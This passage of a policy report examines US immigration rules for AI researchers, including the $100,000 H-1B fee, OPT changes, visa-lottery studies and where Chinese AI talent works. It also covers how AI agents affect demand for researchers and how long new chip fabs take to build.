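|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student visa (F-1) | None | Weeks to months, depending on the consulate | Vetting, length of stay | The visa category itself |
| OPT | None | Weeks, for people already in the country | Nearly everything, including whether it exists | Whether it has a basis in statute |
| H-1B (companies) | 85,000 | 7 to 18 months or more | Order of selection, strictness, some fees | The cap and who is exempt |
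| O-1A | None | A few months | How officials judge the evidence | The legal standard |
| Green card | About 140,000 | A year to well over a decade | Processing speed, which jobs skip labor certification | The total and the country limits |

### The $100,000 payment

On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer paid $100,000. It took effect two days later, on September 21, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025).

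The $100,000 H-1B fee mainly affected people hired from abroad. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee* lists exemptions including existing visas, earlier petitions and approved changes of status inside the United States. A company could therefore hire a foreign student at Stanford without paying the fee, but not an equally qualified graduate in Toronto.

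A frontier developer can afford the payment. Spread over the three years that a first H-1B can last, it comes to about $33,000 a year, a little under a tenth of the $350,000 that a junior research scientist earns at OpenAI or Anthropic. For a university that pays a researcher $90,000, it adds more than a third to the cost of the salary. Most employers also make little use of the program. The National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025) counted 28,277 employers with approval for at least one new H-1B worker in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), and 61 percent of them had approval for only one.

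Twenty states sued over the Trump administration's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled that the fee was a tax that Congress had not authorized (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On July 24, an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). A judge in California also struck down the agencies' policies for collecting the fee, ruling that the agencies had skipped required rulemaking procedures (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

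The administration has one ruling in its favor. After the June defeat, a White House spokesperson said a federal judge in Washington had upheld "a nearly identical order", according to the California Telegraph's *US lawmakers cheer as court blocks USD 100,000 H-1B fee*. On September 18, 2026, the president extended the restriction to September 21, 2027. The extension did not address the court decisions, and the government was still not collecting the fee in late September, according to *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), an explainer from the immigration advocacy group Forum Together. Employers planning for the March 2027 round still have to allow for the fee because a higher court could revive it.

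The payment was in force for 260 days before Judge Sorokin's ruling. That period included the whole March 2026 registration and three quarters of the filing window. Employers that had registered a candidate abroad despite the payment had about three weeks left to file. Those that had not must wait until March 2027 to register, and their candidates cannot start before October 2027. Because registration is yearly, a payment that lasted less than nine months delayed some workers by a full year.

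### Why the H-1B cap still filled

The payment is a rough natural experiment because it applied to workers abroad but not to those already in the United States. The most widely quoted figure, which Forum Together credits to statistics released by the administration, is that 91 percent fewer H-1B petitions were handled through consulates from September 2025 to May 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. USCIS still received enough petitions to fill all 85,000 capped places for fiscal year 2027.

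The two results are compatible because demand for the H-1B far exceeds supply. Employers submitted 211,600 registrations in March 2026, according to SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*. That was 38.5 percent fewer than the year before, but still about two and a half for every place. When employers stopped registering people abroad, candidates inside the country took their places. The share of selected candidates with American advanced degrees rose from 57 percent to 71.5 percent.

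The payment explains only part of the fall in registrations. WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* reproduces official figures showing that eligible registrations had already dropped from 758,994 for fiscal year 2024 to 343,981 for 2026, before the payment was announced. Much of the earlier decline came from a crackdown on multiple registrations for the same person. The registration fee had also risen from $10 to $215.

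Government data on the first step in hiring an H-1B worker also suggest a smaller effect than the 91 percent figure does. Before petitioning for a worker, an employer must file a labor condition application, which commits it to certain wages and working conditions. The Department of Labor's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q1* shows that these applications fell 23.1 percent in the first full quarter after the proclamation. By June 2026, the decline for the fiscal year to date had narrowed to 8.8 percent, according to the department's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2026 Q3* (2026). These figures imply that applications from January to June were only about 5 percent lower than a year before. The data include extensions and two smaller visa programs, so they could obscure a collapse in new hiring from abroad, but they do not suggest that employers gave up on foreign workers in general.

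Visas issued abroad fell much more. Esterline reports that consulates issued 74 percent fewer H-1B visas in February 2026 than in February 2025. The payment probably explains only part of this drop. New workers under the cap start in October, so many of the people collecting visas in February already have H-1B jobs and are exempt from the payment. Consulates had also introduced social media reviews and extra interviews, which affect all applicants.

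The selection method changed at the same time, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Until 2025, USCIS generally drew candidates at random. Under the new rule, a candidate gets one to four entries in the draw, depending on which of four official wage levels the job offer meets. When the government proposed the rule, it expected about 61 percent of candidates at the top level and 15 percent at the bottom level to be selected, compared with about 30 percent of all candidates in a random draw. In the first weighted round, only 17.7 percent of selected registrations were at the lowest level.

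The offered salary determines the wage level, relative to the occupation and area. A new PhD with a $350,000 offer from a frontier developer will normally count as top level, despite having little experience. A start-up that pays a modest salary plus shares may get only one entry for someone just as capable. The 2026 round may therefore have been easier than the previous one for a large AI developer hiring students from American universities, even though the government was restricting the program overall.

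### Measures aimed at people already in the country

Several newer measures would affect the students and graduates to whom the $100,000 payment did not apply. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap, wherever the worker lives. The stated purpose is to recover the government's costs of running the immigration system. According to the law firm Ogletree (2026), the department identified about $8.78 billion of costs at six agencies and divided them by 85,000 petitions. The fee would apply to petitions filed in 2027 if the department finalizes the rule, which it had not done by late November.

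This proposal could reduce the number of H-1B workers because its charge would apply to every candidate. The first payment did not reduce the number in capped places, and was unlikely to, because employers could avoid it by hiring locally. There were 211,600 registrations for 85,000 places, so demand would have to fall by about 60 percent before places went unused.

Proposed fees for OPT would affect graduates before they reach the H-1B stage. In October 2026 the department proposed charging universities $70,000 for a student's first OPT recommendation and $30,000 for each later one. A STEM graduate who used all three years would cost the university $100,000, and a company that then hired the same person on an H-1B would owe another $103,265. O'Brien expects fees of this size to "essentially destroy the OPT program". Comments closed on November 9, and the rule still has to be finalized. OPT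 has no cap and no queue of replacements, so each graduate who is priced out reduces the workforce by one.

Other changes took effect faster because they were less formal. On August 24, 2026, officials issued guidance that allows CPT only if the degree program requires the internship of every student. Within weeks, Harvard, MIT and other universities paused some authorizations, Forum Together reports. A separate rule, published in July and scheduled to take effect on September 15, gives students a fixed date by which they must leave or get an extension. Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) warns that many graduates will now need two approvals instead of one before they can start work.

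Approval has become harder to get for the most accomplished researchers without any new rule. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that approvals of EB-1A green cards had "plummeted" since the president's return to office, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Denials Soar for ‘Extraordinary Ability’ Visa Program* (2026). USCIS data for October to December 2025 already showed lower approval rates for both EB-1A and O-1A, according to Beyond Border's *USCIS Releases Q1 FY2026 Case Processing Data* (2026), though approvals in a related category for work in the national interest rose slightly. Because the legal criteria are open to interpretation, officials can apply them more strictly from one day to the next, and applicants learn of the change only when refusals arrive.

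Slow processing also restricts immigration. Esterline found that USCIS completed 41 percent fewer cases in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, even though it received 34 percent fewer forms. The median wait for a work permit based on a pending green card application rose from 2.2 to 6.4 months.

### Wages, outsourcing and displaced workers

Supporters of restriction argue that the H-1B and OPT mostly bring in ordinary workers who cost less than Americans, rather than rare talent. The September 2025 proclamation (Federal Register, 2025) makes this case against outsourcing companies, which supply computer staff to other firms. It says the share of H-1B workers in information technology rose from 32 percent in 2003 to an average of more than 65 percent in the last five fiscal years. It also cites a study in which employers saved 36 percent on entry-level H-1B positions.

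Critics object to OPT partly on constitutional grounds, because an agency created the program in 1992 and Congress never voted on it. Joseph Edlow, who now leads USCIS, told senators at his confirmation hearing that he wanted to end work permits for students after they leave school (Fishman 2025, *OPT Needs to End*). Critics also object that employers pay no payroll taxes on many OPT workers, which saves them around 8 percent per employee, according to a 2018 statement by Senator Chuck Grassley cited in The American Mind's *An Immigration Scheme That's Undermining America*. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Prioritize American Graduates, Not Foreigners Who Promised to Go Home* adds that 9.3 percent of college graduates aged 20 to 24 were unemployed in August 2025, compared with 3.6 percent of those aged 25 to 34.

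The tax advantage is real, and Congress could remove it without ending OPT. The unemployment figures are weaker evidence, because they cover graduates in every subject, including many that few OPT workers studied, and because new graduates usually have more trouble finding work than people with ten years' experience.

The National Foundation for American Policy's *Analysis of Claims in Presidential Proclamation on H-1B Visas* (2025) argues that officials decided on the ban first and looked for supporting material afterwards. It also reports that 95 percent of the employers approved for new H-1B workers in fiscal year 2025 were approved for ten or fewer. That weakens the claim that the program is run for outsourcers, although a few very large users can still account for a big share of the visas. Forum Together cites research finding that restrictions on H-1B workers do not necessarily create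 jobs for Americans, partly because companies can move the work abroad.

The policy has had some success in meeting its own aims. *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that registrations by large outsourcing firms fell by 92 percent. Weighting the visa lottery by salary also directly addresses the complaint about cheap labor. That complaint is a much weaker reason for treating people with extraordinary ability more strictly, or for charging the same fee on every petition, whether it is for an outsourcer's junior programmer or a specialist in training large models.

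### What liberalization has achieved

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden tried to use the same powers to ease immigration. He directed the State Department to make visa appointments easier to get and to consider letting more people renew visas without leaving the country. He also directed the Department of Homeland Security to clarify the immigration routes for AI experts, and the Department of Labor to ask the public whether more occupations should be exempt from labor certification.

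The results were modest. The State Department opened a renewal trial in January 2024 with 20,000 places, but it had planned the trial before the order, and only people who already held H-1B visas could take part. The trial saved them trips abroad but added no workers. The Department of Labor asked its question in December 2023 but had not changed its list of occupations by the time President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. New guidance did make the extraordinary-ability criteria clearer for AI researchers, but its effect is hard to separate from that of similar guidance issued in January 2022, which had already encouraged more STEM applicants.

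Other countries have quickly opened immigration routes for skilled workers. In June 2023 Canada announced a three-year work permit for people with H-1B visas in the United States. Applications opened 19 days later, and applicants filled all 10,000 places within two days. This is good evidence of demand, although applying costs little and does not oblige anyone to move. In its 2025 budget, Canada promised another accelerated route for H-1B holders.

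Britain's Global Talent visa opened in February 2020, less than four weeks after the government announced it. It replaced a similar visa that had an annual limit. The new visa has no limit, and applicants don't need a job offer. An expert body such as the Royal Society first assesses the applicant, which can take up to eight weeks. The visa decision normally takes another three weeks for people applying from abroad. In 2025 a five-year visa cost about £6,000 per person, most of which was a health charge paid in advance. That year Britain also set up a £54 million fund to bring over 60 to 80 researchers, a small number even for a single AI company.

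China's K visa, for young foreign STEM graduates, took effect on October 1, 2025, about seven weeks after its announcement. Holders need no Chinese employer or invitation. When the visa opened, the government had not explained the age limits or which universities qualified. Many Chinese internet users objected that Chinese graduates could not find jobs. The visa makes entry easier but does not provide permanent residence, and language remains a barrier for many foreign researchers.

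### Is restriction faster?

Deciding to tighten immigration rules is not inherently faster than deciding to loosen them. The government can do either through an executive order, informal guidance or a full rule, and its choice among these explains most of the difference in timing.

| Measure | Direction | From public proposal or announcement to legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two more years of OPT for STEM graduates, first version (2008) | Opening | Same day |
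| $100,000 H-1B payment (2025) | Restriction | 2 days |
| Canada's permit for H-1B holders (2023) | Opening | 19 days |
| Britain's Global Talent visa (2020) | Opening | Under 4 weeks |
| China's K visa (2025) | Opening | 7 weeks |
| H-1B selection by wage (2025–2026) | Redistribution | 5 months |
| Fixed end dates for student stays (2025–2026) | Restriction | About 12 months, as scheduled |
| Broader H-1B exemptions and smoother student transitions (2023–2025) | Opening | 15 months |

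The American measures that took effect fastest were also the easiest to challenge. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security extended OPT for STEM graduates (at first by 17 months) without asking for public comments. A judge struck the rule down for this in 2015, and the department replaced it in 2016 after taking comments. The California judge found a similar fault with the $100,000 payment, which lasted less than nine months, while the 2008 extension had lasted for years.

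Once in force, a restriction works more reliably than an expansion. A researcher needs every stage of the route to be open, so closing one stops them, while opening one helps only if the next has room. If an agency doubled the number of foreign graduates on OPT, the extra graduates could work for up to three years, but then twice as many people would compete for the same 85,000 H-1B places. Only Congress can raise that number. In 2000 it raised the main cap to 195,000 for three years, after which the cap returned to 65,000.

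The queue also protects the H-1B program from mild restrictions, as the 2026 round showed. O-1A, OPT and student visas have no such protection, so refusals immediately reduce the number of people who can come or stay. Reforming these uncapped stages can also quickly increase that number, especially among people who are already in the country and have a job offer. Reps. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, want to write OPT into law, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Trump threatening international students and new bill could help stop him* (2026). Their bill would add no places, but it would prevent an agency from abolishing the program on its own.

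People also react to the rules they expect to face when they graduate. Esterline reports that in October 2026, before any OPT fee had taken effect, there were over 62,000 fewer active records of international STEM students than a year earlier. A student who stayed away that autumn would have been ready for work in 2028 after a two-year master's, or in the early 2030s after a doctorate. If the government reversed every restriction tomorrow, employers could quickly hire more of the graduates already in the country, but there would still be fewer new graduates in later years.

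## What extra researchers add, and how soon

Visa rules determine when a researcher may start work, but AI development benefits only once that researcher has produced something useful. How long that takes depends on the researcher.

| Who is added | Time before they start work | What the country gains |
|---|---|---|
| An established researcher who changes employer | Weeks within a country, a few months from abroad | An experienced researcher, but only if they come from abroad |
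| A new doctoral graduate of an American university | Weeks, with a job offer and OPT | A trained researcher who might otherwise leave |
| A student who has not yet arrived | Two years for a master's, often five or more for a doctorate | A new researcher, if they finish and stay |

Yang Zhilin's career shows how much longer a country can wait for results from a student than from an established researcher. Yang graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI. By December 2025 its Kimi models were among the best open models in the world, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). That was less than three years after he returned as an established researcher, but about ten years after he left as a student. Moonshot also raised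 more than a billion dollars, so Yang did not have to wait for equipment or colleagues.

The best evidence on what an average newcomer adds comes from studies of scientists and inventors in general, rather than from individual careers. These studies count patents or papers instead of AI models. In several of them, who came depended on chance or politics. This matters because talented people tend to move to places that are already doing well, so simply comparing places with more and fewer newcomers would overstate the newcomers' effect.

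### Chemists and mathematicians

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. By 1941 German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists, and 26 of these later worked in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger measured what happened to American chemistry afterwards.

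Moser and her co-authors compared 166 patent classes in which German and Austrian academic chemists held American patents. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these, and the other 106 served as a comparison. They then counted patents by American inventors in each class, leaving out the émigrés' own. The average rose from 149 a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, but only from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. After adjusting for other influences, such as the age of each technology, their most cautious estimate was 75 extra patents per class per year, an increase of 31 percent.

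The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom. Moser and colleagues therefore looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever those chemists later went, because nobody had chosen these fields with an American career in mind. The estimated increase then rose to 71 percent. One likely reason is that the United States did not get the best émigrés or let them into the best fields. Many went to Britain first, and some American employers refused to hire Jewish chemists. The results are less certain when the analysis allows for each class's own earlier trend, though the yearly estimates stay about the same size.

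The émigrés' effect on American patenting was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, 20 to 30 years after the dismissals. Patents took an average of 3.3 years from application to issue, and many émigrés struggled to find jobs in the 1930s. Their American co-inventors became active in the new fields mainly after 1940. Most of the gain came from people who entered those fields because of the émigrés, and most of these people had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Inventors already in those fields did not become more productive.

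After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), a summary of research by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive in the years after 1992. These Americans were also more likely to move to weaker institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' own work made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

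Moser and colleagues suggest that the mathematicians were competing for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. Chemistry probably had more room to grow, since companies could open new laboratories and staff them.

An AI developer that rations chips among its staff is closer to the mathematicians' case, so immigration reform could achieve far more if it came with more compute.

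### Why the visa lottery studies disagree

The H-1B lottery is close to an experiment, because it picks at random among employers that all wanted to hire a foreign worker. Economists have used it to compare winners with losers, but they disagree about how winning affects a company.

In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021) matched the visa lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 to tax records and patents. A company that won one more visa employed about 1.5 fewer other workers, although the data are also consistent with one-for-one replacement. Patenting did not increase in the eight years after the lottery. For companies with ten employees or fewer, the results rule out a rise of more than about half a percent. They also found some signs of higher profits and lower pay per employee, as one would expect if companies used the program to save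 money.

*Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2021) found that winning visas in the lottery brought start-ups clear benefits within three years. The start-ups applied for an average of 2.5 visas each, so luck made a big difference to the share they won. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that share, which is a fairly typical piece of good luck.

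| Outcome for the start-up | Increase | Relative to the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Received outside funding within three years | 4.4 percentage points | 10% higher |
| Went public or was acquired within three years | 1.4 percentage points | 14% higher |
| Number of patents | | 5.8% higher |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the lotteries worked. In 2006 and 2007 most employers got visas in order of application, and the government drew lots only among petitions that arrived on the day the cap was reached. Dimmock and colleagues note that the lottery decided only about 150 visas in 2006. An employer that badly needed someone would have applied earlier. Dimmock and colleagues instead used four years in which all 85,000 visas went through a lottery.

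Besides studying the small lotteries, Doran and colleagues tried several other methods, including one based on the full lottery for fiscal year 2008, and looked separately at companies that had patented before. They still found no meaningful increase in patents. Dimmock and colleagues object that the 2008 test used paperwork from the wrong months to identify which companies had applied.

The kind of job probably explains more than the statistics do. Doran and colleagues report that most H-1B applications were for "systems analysis and programming", at salaries closer to those of computer support staff than to those of software engineers. In the start-up study, winning a visa helped companies raise funding mainly when they offered more than the standard wage for the job. Someone who trains large models is much more like the well-paid start-up employee, so three years is a reasonable guess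 for when the hire starts to benefit the company. The government now selects H-1B candidates by wage, which should also move more visas toward jobs like this.

Neither study measures the effect on the country as a whole. A programmer who doesn't get a job at one company may get one at another, and a start-up that attracts more investors may be taking them from a competitor.

A company that can't get a visa for someone may also hire that person abroad. The economist Britta Glennon studied this in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), using the fall in the H-1B cap in 2004. Afterward, multinational companies that depended more on the program expanded their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon estimates that they added about 0.4 jobs abroad for every visa refused, and 0.9 at the most international companies. Hiring abroad reduces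 the harm to AI developers, because an engineer in Toronto can run experiments on chips in Texas. The United States still loses the taxes, any future start-ups and the help the engineer would have given to colleagues nearby.

### A third of American innovation

That help to colleagues is a large part of what immigrants contribute. Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues (2022), in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States*, identified immigrants by the age at which they received a Social Security number. People who came to the United States at 20 or older made up 16 percent of the country's inventors between 1990 and 2016 but produced 23 percent of its patents.

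Kermani and McQuade (2025), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*, studied inventors who had died young to measure how immigrant inventors affect other people's output. They report that an immigrant's death reduced the output of former co-inventors by about 16 percent, compared with 9 percent for the death of an inventor born in the United States. The decline was gradual and long-lasting, so collaborators did not easily find a replacement.

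Counting this influence, Bernstein and colleagues credit immigrants with 32 percent of American innovation, more than half of it through the work of US-born collaborators. (An earlier version of *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* put the total at 36 percent.) Innovation would not necessarily have been a third lower without them, because employers would have given some of their jobs to other people. A government also can't use an average over 26 years to predict what the next thousand visas would achieve.

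*Immigration, Innovation, and Growth* (Terry, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. New immigrants often settle where people from the same country already live. The study used 130 years of migration records to predict where these communities would form, without relying on local economic conditions. It then compared counties that received many immigrants for this reason with counties that received few.

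An extra 10,000 immigrants raised a county's growth in patenting over five years by about a quarter. Domestic inventors accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. The effect was five times as large when the immigrants had 3.7 more years of schooling than average, roughly the length of a university degree.

Terry and colleagues also estimate that a 1 percent increase in research workers raises local research output by 0.8 percent. At that rate, 20 percent more researchers would produce about 16 percent more research. Using the figure of about 0.3 from the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, the same increase in researchers would produce only about 6 percent more. The estimates probably differ because money and equipment tend to follow people into a growing county, while a developer's new staff may have to share the chips it already has.

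### Where top AI researchers come from

The United States depends heavily on researchers who grew up in China. The Paulson Institute, a think tank, sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and recorded where they earned their first degree and where they worked. The table combines figures from Sheehan and Zhuang with one from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

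| Top AI researchers in the samples | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 29% | nearly half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Share of those at US institutions who came from China | 27% | 38% |

Chinese researchers at American institutions made up 16 percent of the whole sample in both 2019 (27 percent of 59) and 2022 (38 percent of 42), which can be calculated by multiplying the last row by the second. The rise in the last row therefore doesn't show that the United States became better at attracting Chinese researchers. China's share of the world's top researchers grew greatly in those three years, but almost all of the growth stayed outside the United States. The share of Chinese researchers working at American institutions fell from 56 percent in 2019 to about a third in 2022.

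Those who do come have mostly stayed. CSET found that, through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese nationals with American doctorates in AI remained for at least five years. Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of the 100 Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample who had been working at US institutions, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, 10 had gone to China and 3 were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

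This is a loss of just over 2 percent a year, despite visa delays, the pandemic and several failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists. Among skilled migrants worldwide, a third go home within five years, according to Kermani and McQuade. But people who had published at a leading conference by 2019 were well established, so their low departure rate is weak evidence of whether a 22-year-old in Beijing will apply to an American university today.

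Chinese developers also depend less on returning researchers than Yang's example suggests. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on five papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

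China has also spent heavily on bringing scientists home. Its Young Thousand Talents program offered early-career scientists abroad a position and generous research money. Shi, Liu and Wang found in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (2023) that the program attracted strong scientists but generally not the very best. After returning, they published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. Larger budgets and teams explained the gain.

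The study covers science in general, so it doesn't show how well such a program works for AI. But it suggests that a country gets more from returning scientists if it equips them well. For AI researchers, that means providing chips, which is harder for China than paying salaries.

### Does hosting foreign researchers leak knowledge?

Foreign researchers do take some of what they learn in the United States with them when they leave. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved to China, two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Critics can reasonably ask why the United States should train the people who run its competitors.

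Whether China benefits when the United States admits these researchers depends on what they would have done otherwise. If the United States admits 100 researchers like those in the sample, about 10 end up in China. If it turns them all away and only half go into AI research in China, China has 50. China would gain more from their admission only if each person who returned was worth more than five who had never left.

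On average, training abroad makes only a modest difference. Kermani and McQuade compared people who returned from the United States to emerging economies with similar colleagues who stayed at home. The returnees earned about 8 percent more, or 13 percent more if they spent at least five years away. A founder such as Yang may well be worth more than five ordinary researchers, but he was probably exceptional before he left Beijing, and refusing him a visa would not have changed that.

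Immigrant inventors also help bring foreign ideas into the country, because they draw more on foreign technology than their American colleagues do.

The argument is weaker for people who have access to a developer's most valuable secrets, such as the weights of an unreleased model. One person who copies those could do more damage than dozens of returning graduates. A developer can limit that access for all its staff, which also protects it against thieves who are American citizens. Treating a whole nationality as suspect also does harm. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. If such measures persuade more people to leave, those people will take abroad the knowledge that the measures are meant to protect.

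The balance could change if far fewer new arrivals stayed than in the 2019 group, since the United States would then be training a larger share of its competitors' staff. The fees and delays now facing foreign graduates make such a drop more likely, because they push people out just after the country has trained them.

### What AI agents change

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do a lot of the work that developers used to hire people for. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports this figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to the filing, code contributed per engineer each day was also more than 45 times the 2024 level.

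Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage may be inaccurate.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

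These figures weaken the case for immigration as a way to speed up AI. A developer with enough chips can start another thousand agents in an afternoon, while a new doctoral student needs years of training. If a reform mainly brings in people to write routine code, it adds coding capacity that the leading developers already have plenty of.

The usual reply is that good judgement about what to try remains scarce. Anthropic's own figures give this some support, since code per engineer rose more than 45-fold while its models improved only about twice as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Still, the gap is so wide that writing code can't have been the main thing holding back progress.

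Agents may even make judgement more valuable. They can propose and program far more experiments than a developer has chips to run, so somebody has to decide which ones to run. A researcher's choices now direct the work of many agents, so bad choices waste much more than the researcher's own time. This favors experienced researchers, who are also the quickest to arrive.

It is less clear how long people will keep this advantage. Leading research involves judgement, and in six months Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. Even if people remain better at choosing research directions, developers may need only a few hundred people to do so.

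Uncertainty about how long AI developers will need human researchers matters most for students. An established researcher who arrives in early 2027 can be useful within months, while the work is still much as it is today. A student who starts a doctorate that autumn will probably finish in 2032 or later. Admitting that student will help AI development only if developers still need human researchers then, though a country has many other reasons to want more scientists.

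## How long a new chip factory takes, and what subsidies and permits can shorten

A new chip factory takes years, while a country can bring in an experienced researcher within months. C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told investors on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that building a factory takes two to three years and ramping up production takes another one to two.

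AI companies need more chip factories now. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he had recently asked large cloud companies whether a lack of electricity would hold back their data centers. He said they told him they had started working on power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

Governments have responded with grants, tax credits, tariffs and exemptions from environmental review. These measures have affected where companies build fabs much more than how soon the fabs produce chips.

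### From an empty site to a working server

The table gives rough durations for a leading-edge fab.

| Step | Usual time | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | 6 to 18 months | Environmental reviews, water and power connections |
| Building and cleanroom | 1 to 3 years | Shortage of experienced construction crews |
| Tool installation | 6 to 12 months | Late deliveries, too few specialist technicians |
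| Qualification | 3 to 12 months | Failed test wafers, customers' own checks |
| Ramp-up to full volume | 1 to 2 years | Low yield, tools still to come |
| Processing each batch of wafers | About 3 months | Hundreds of steps in sequence |
| Packaging and testing | Several weeks | Lack of packaging capacity or memory |
| Installation in a data center | About 3 months | Lack of power, racks or space |

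Companies overlap many of these steps, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the individual steps. They order tools while the building is still going up, and they sell chips long before the fab reaches full capacity.

Few sites suit a chip factory, or fab. VerWey (2021), in the CSET paper *No Permits, No Fabs*, estimates that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The ground must be almost free of vibration, which rules out earthquake zones and plots beside highways. The company also needs permits for the unusual chemicals and gases it will use.

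**Building.** A large fab can have 40,000 square meters of cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of dust. Herbert Blaschitz is an executive at Exyte, a construction company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. He put the total cost at more than $20 billion, including only $4 billion to $6 billion for the building, Semiconductor Digest reported. Most of the rest pays for about 2,000 machines, which have an average of 50 connections each to pipes, power and other systems.

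Before the chipmaking machines arrive, TSMC checks that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Each machine ships in 40 freight containers, on three cargo planes and 20 trucks.

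**Qualification.** Engineers then run test wafers until the line gives consistent results. Each customer also has to check that its designs work there. Partly for this reason, a building's completion date is a poor guide to when chips will ship.

**Ramp-up.** At first many chips have defects. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*),

where *A* is the area of the chip in square centimeters and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Because area is in the exponent, a new fab struggles with large chips for much longer than with small ones.

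| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone processor | Yield of an 8.1 cm² AI processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

An H100 measures about 8.1 square centimeters. Its actual yield is higher than the table suggests, because designers include spare circuits and can switch off a faulty part. Still, a fab with 0.5 defects per square centimeter could sell most of its phone chips while throwing away nearly all its AI processors. A new fab may therefore help phone makers a year or more before it helps AI developers.

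### Why American fabs take longer

VerWey calculated the average time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Blaschitz's figures cover more of the process, because they begin with design and permits.

| Place | VerWey, 1990–2020 | VerWey, 2010–2020 | Exyte, including design and permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 736 days (all the Americas) | 918 days | 38 months |
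| Europe | 690 days (with the Middle East) | – | 34 months |
| China | 701 days | 675 days | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days | About 20 months |
| South Korea | 620 days | – | – |
| Japan | 584 days | – | – |

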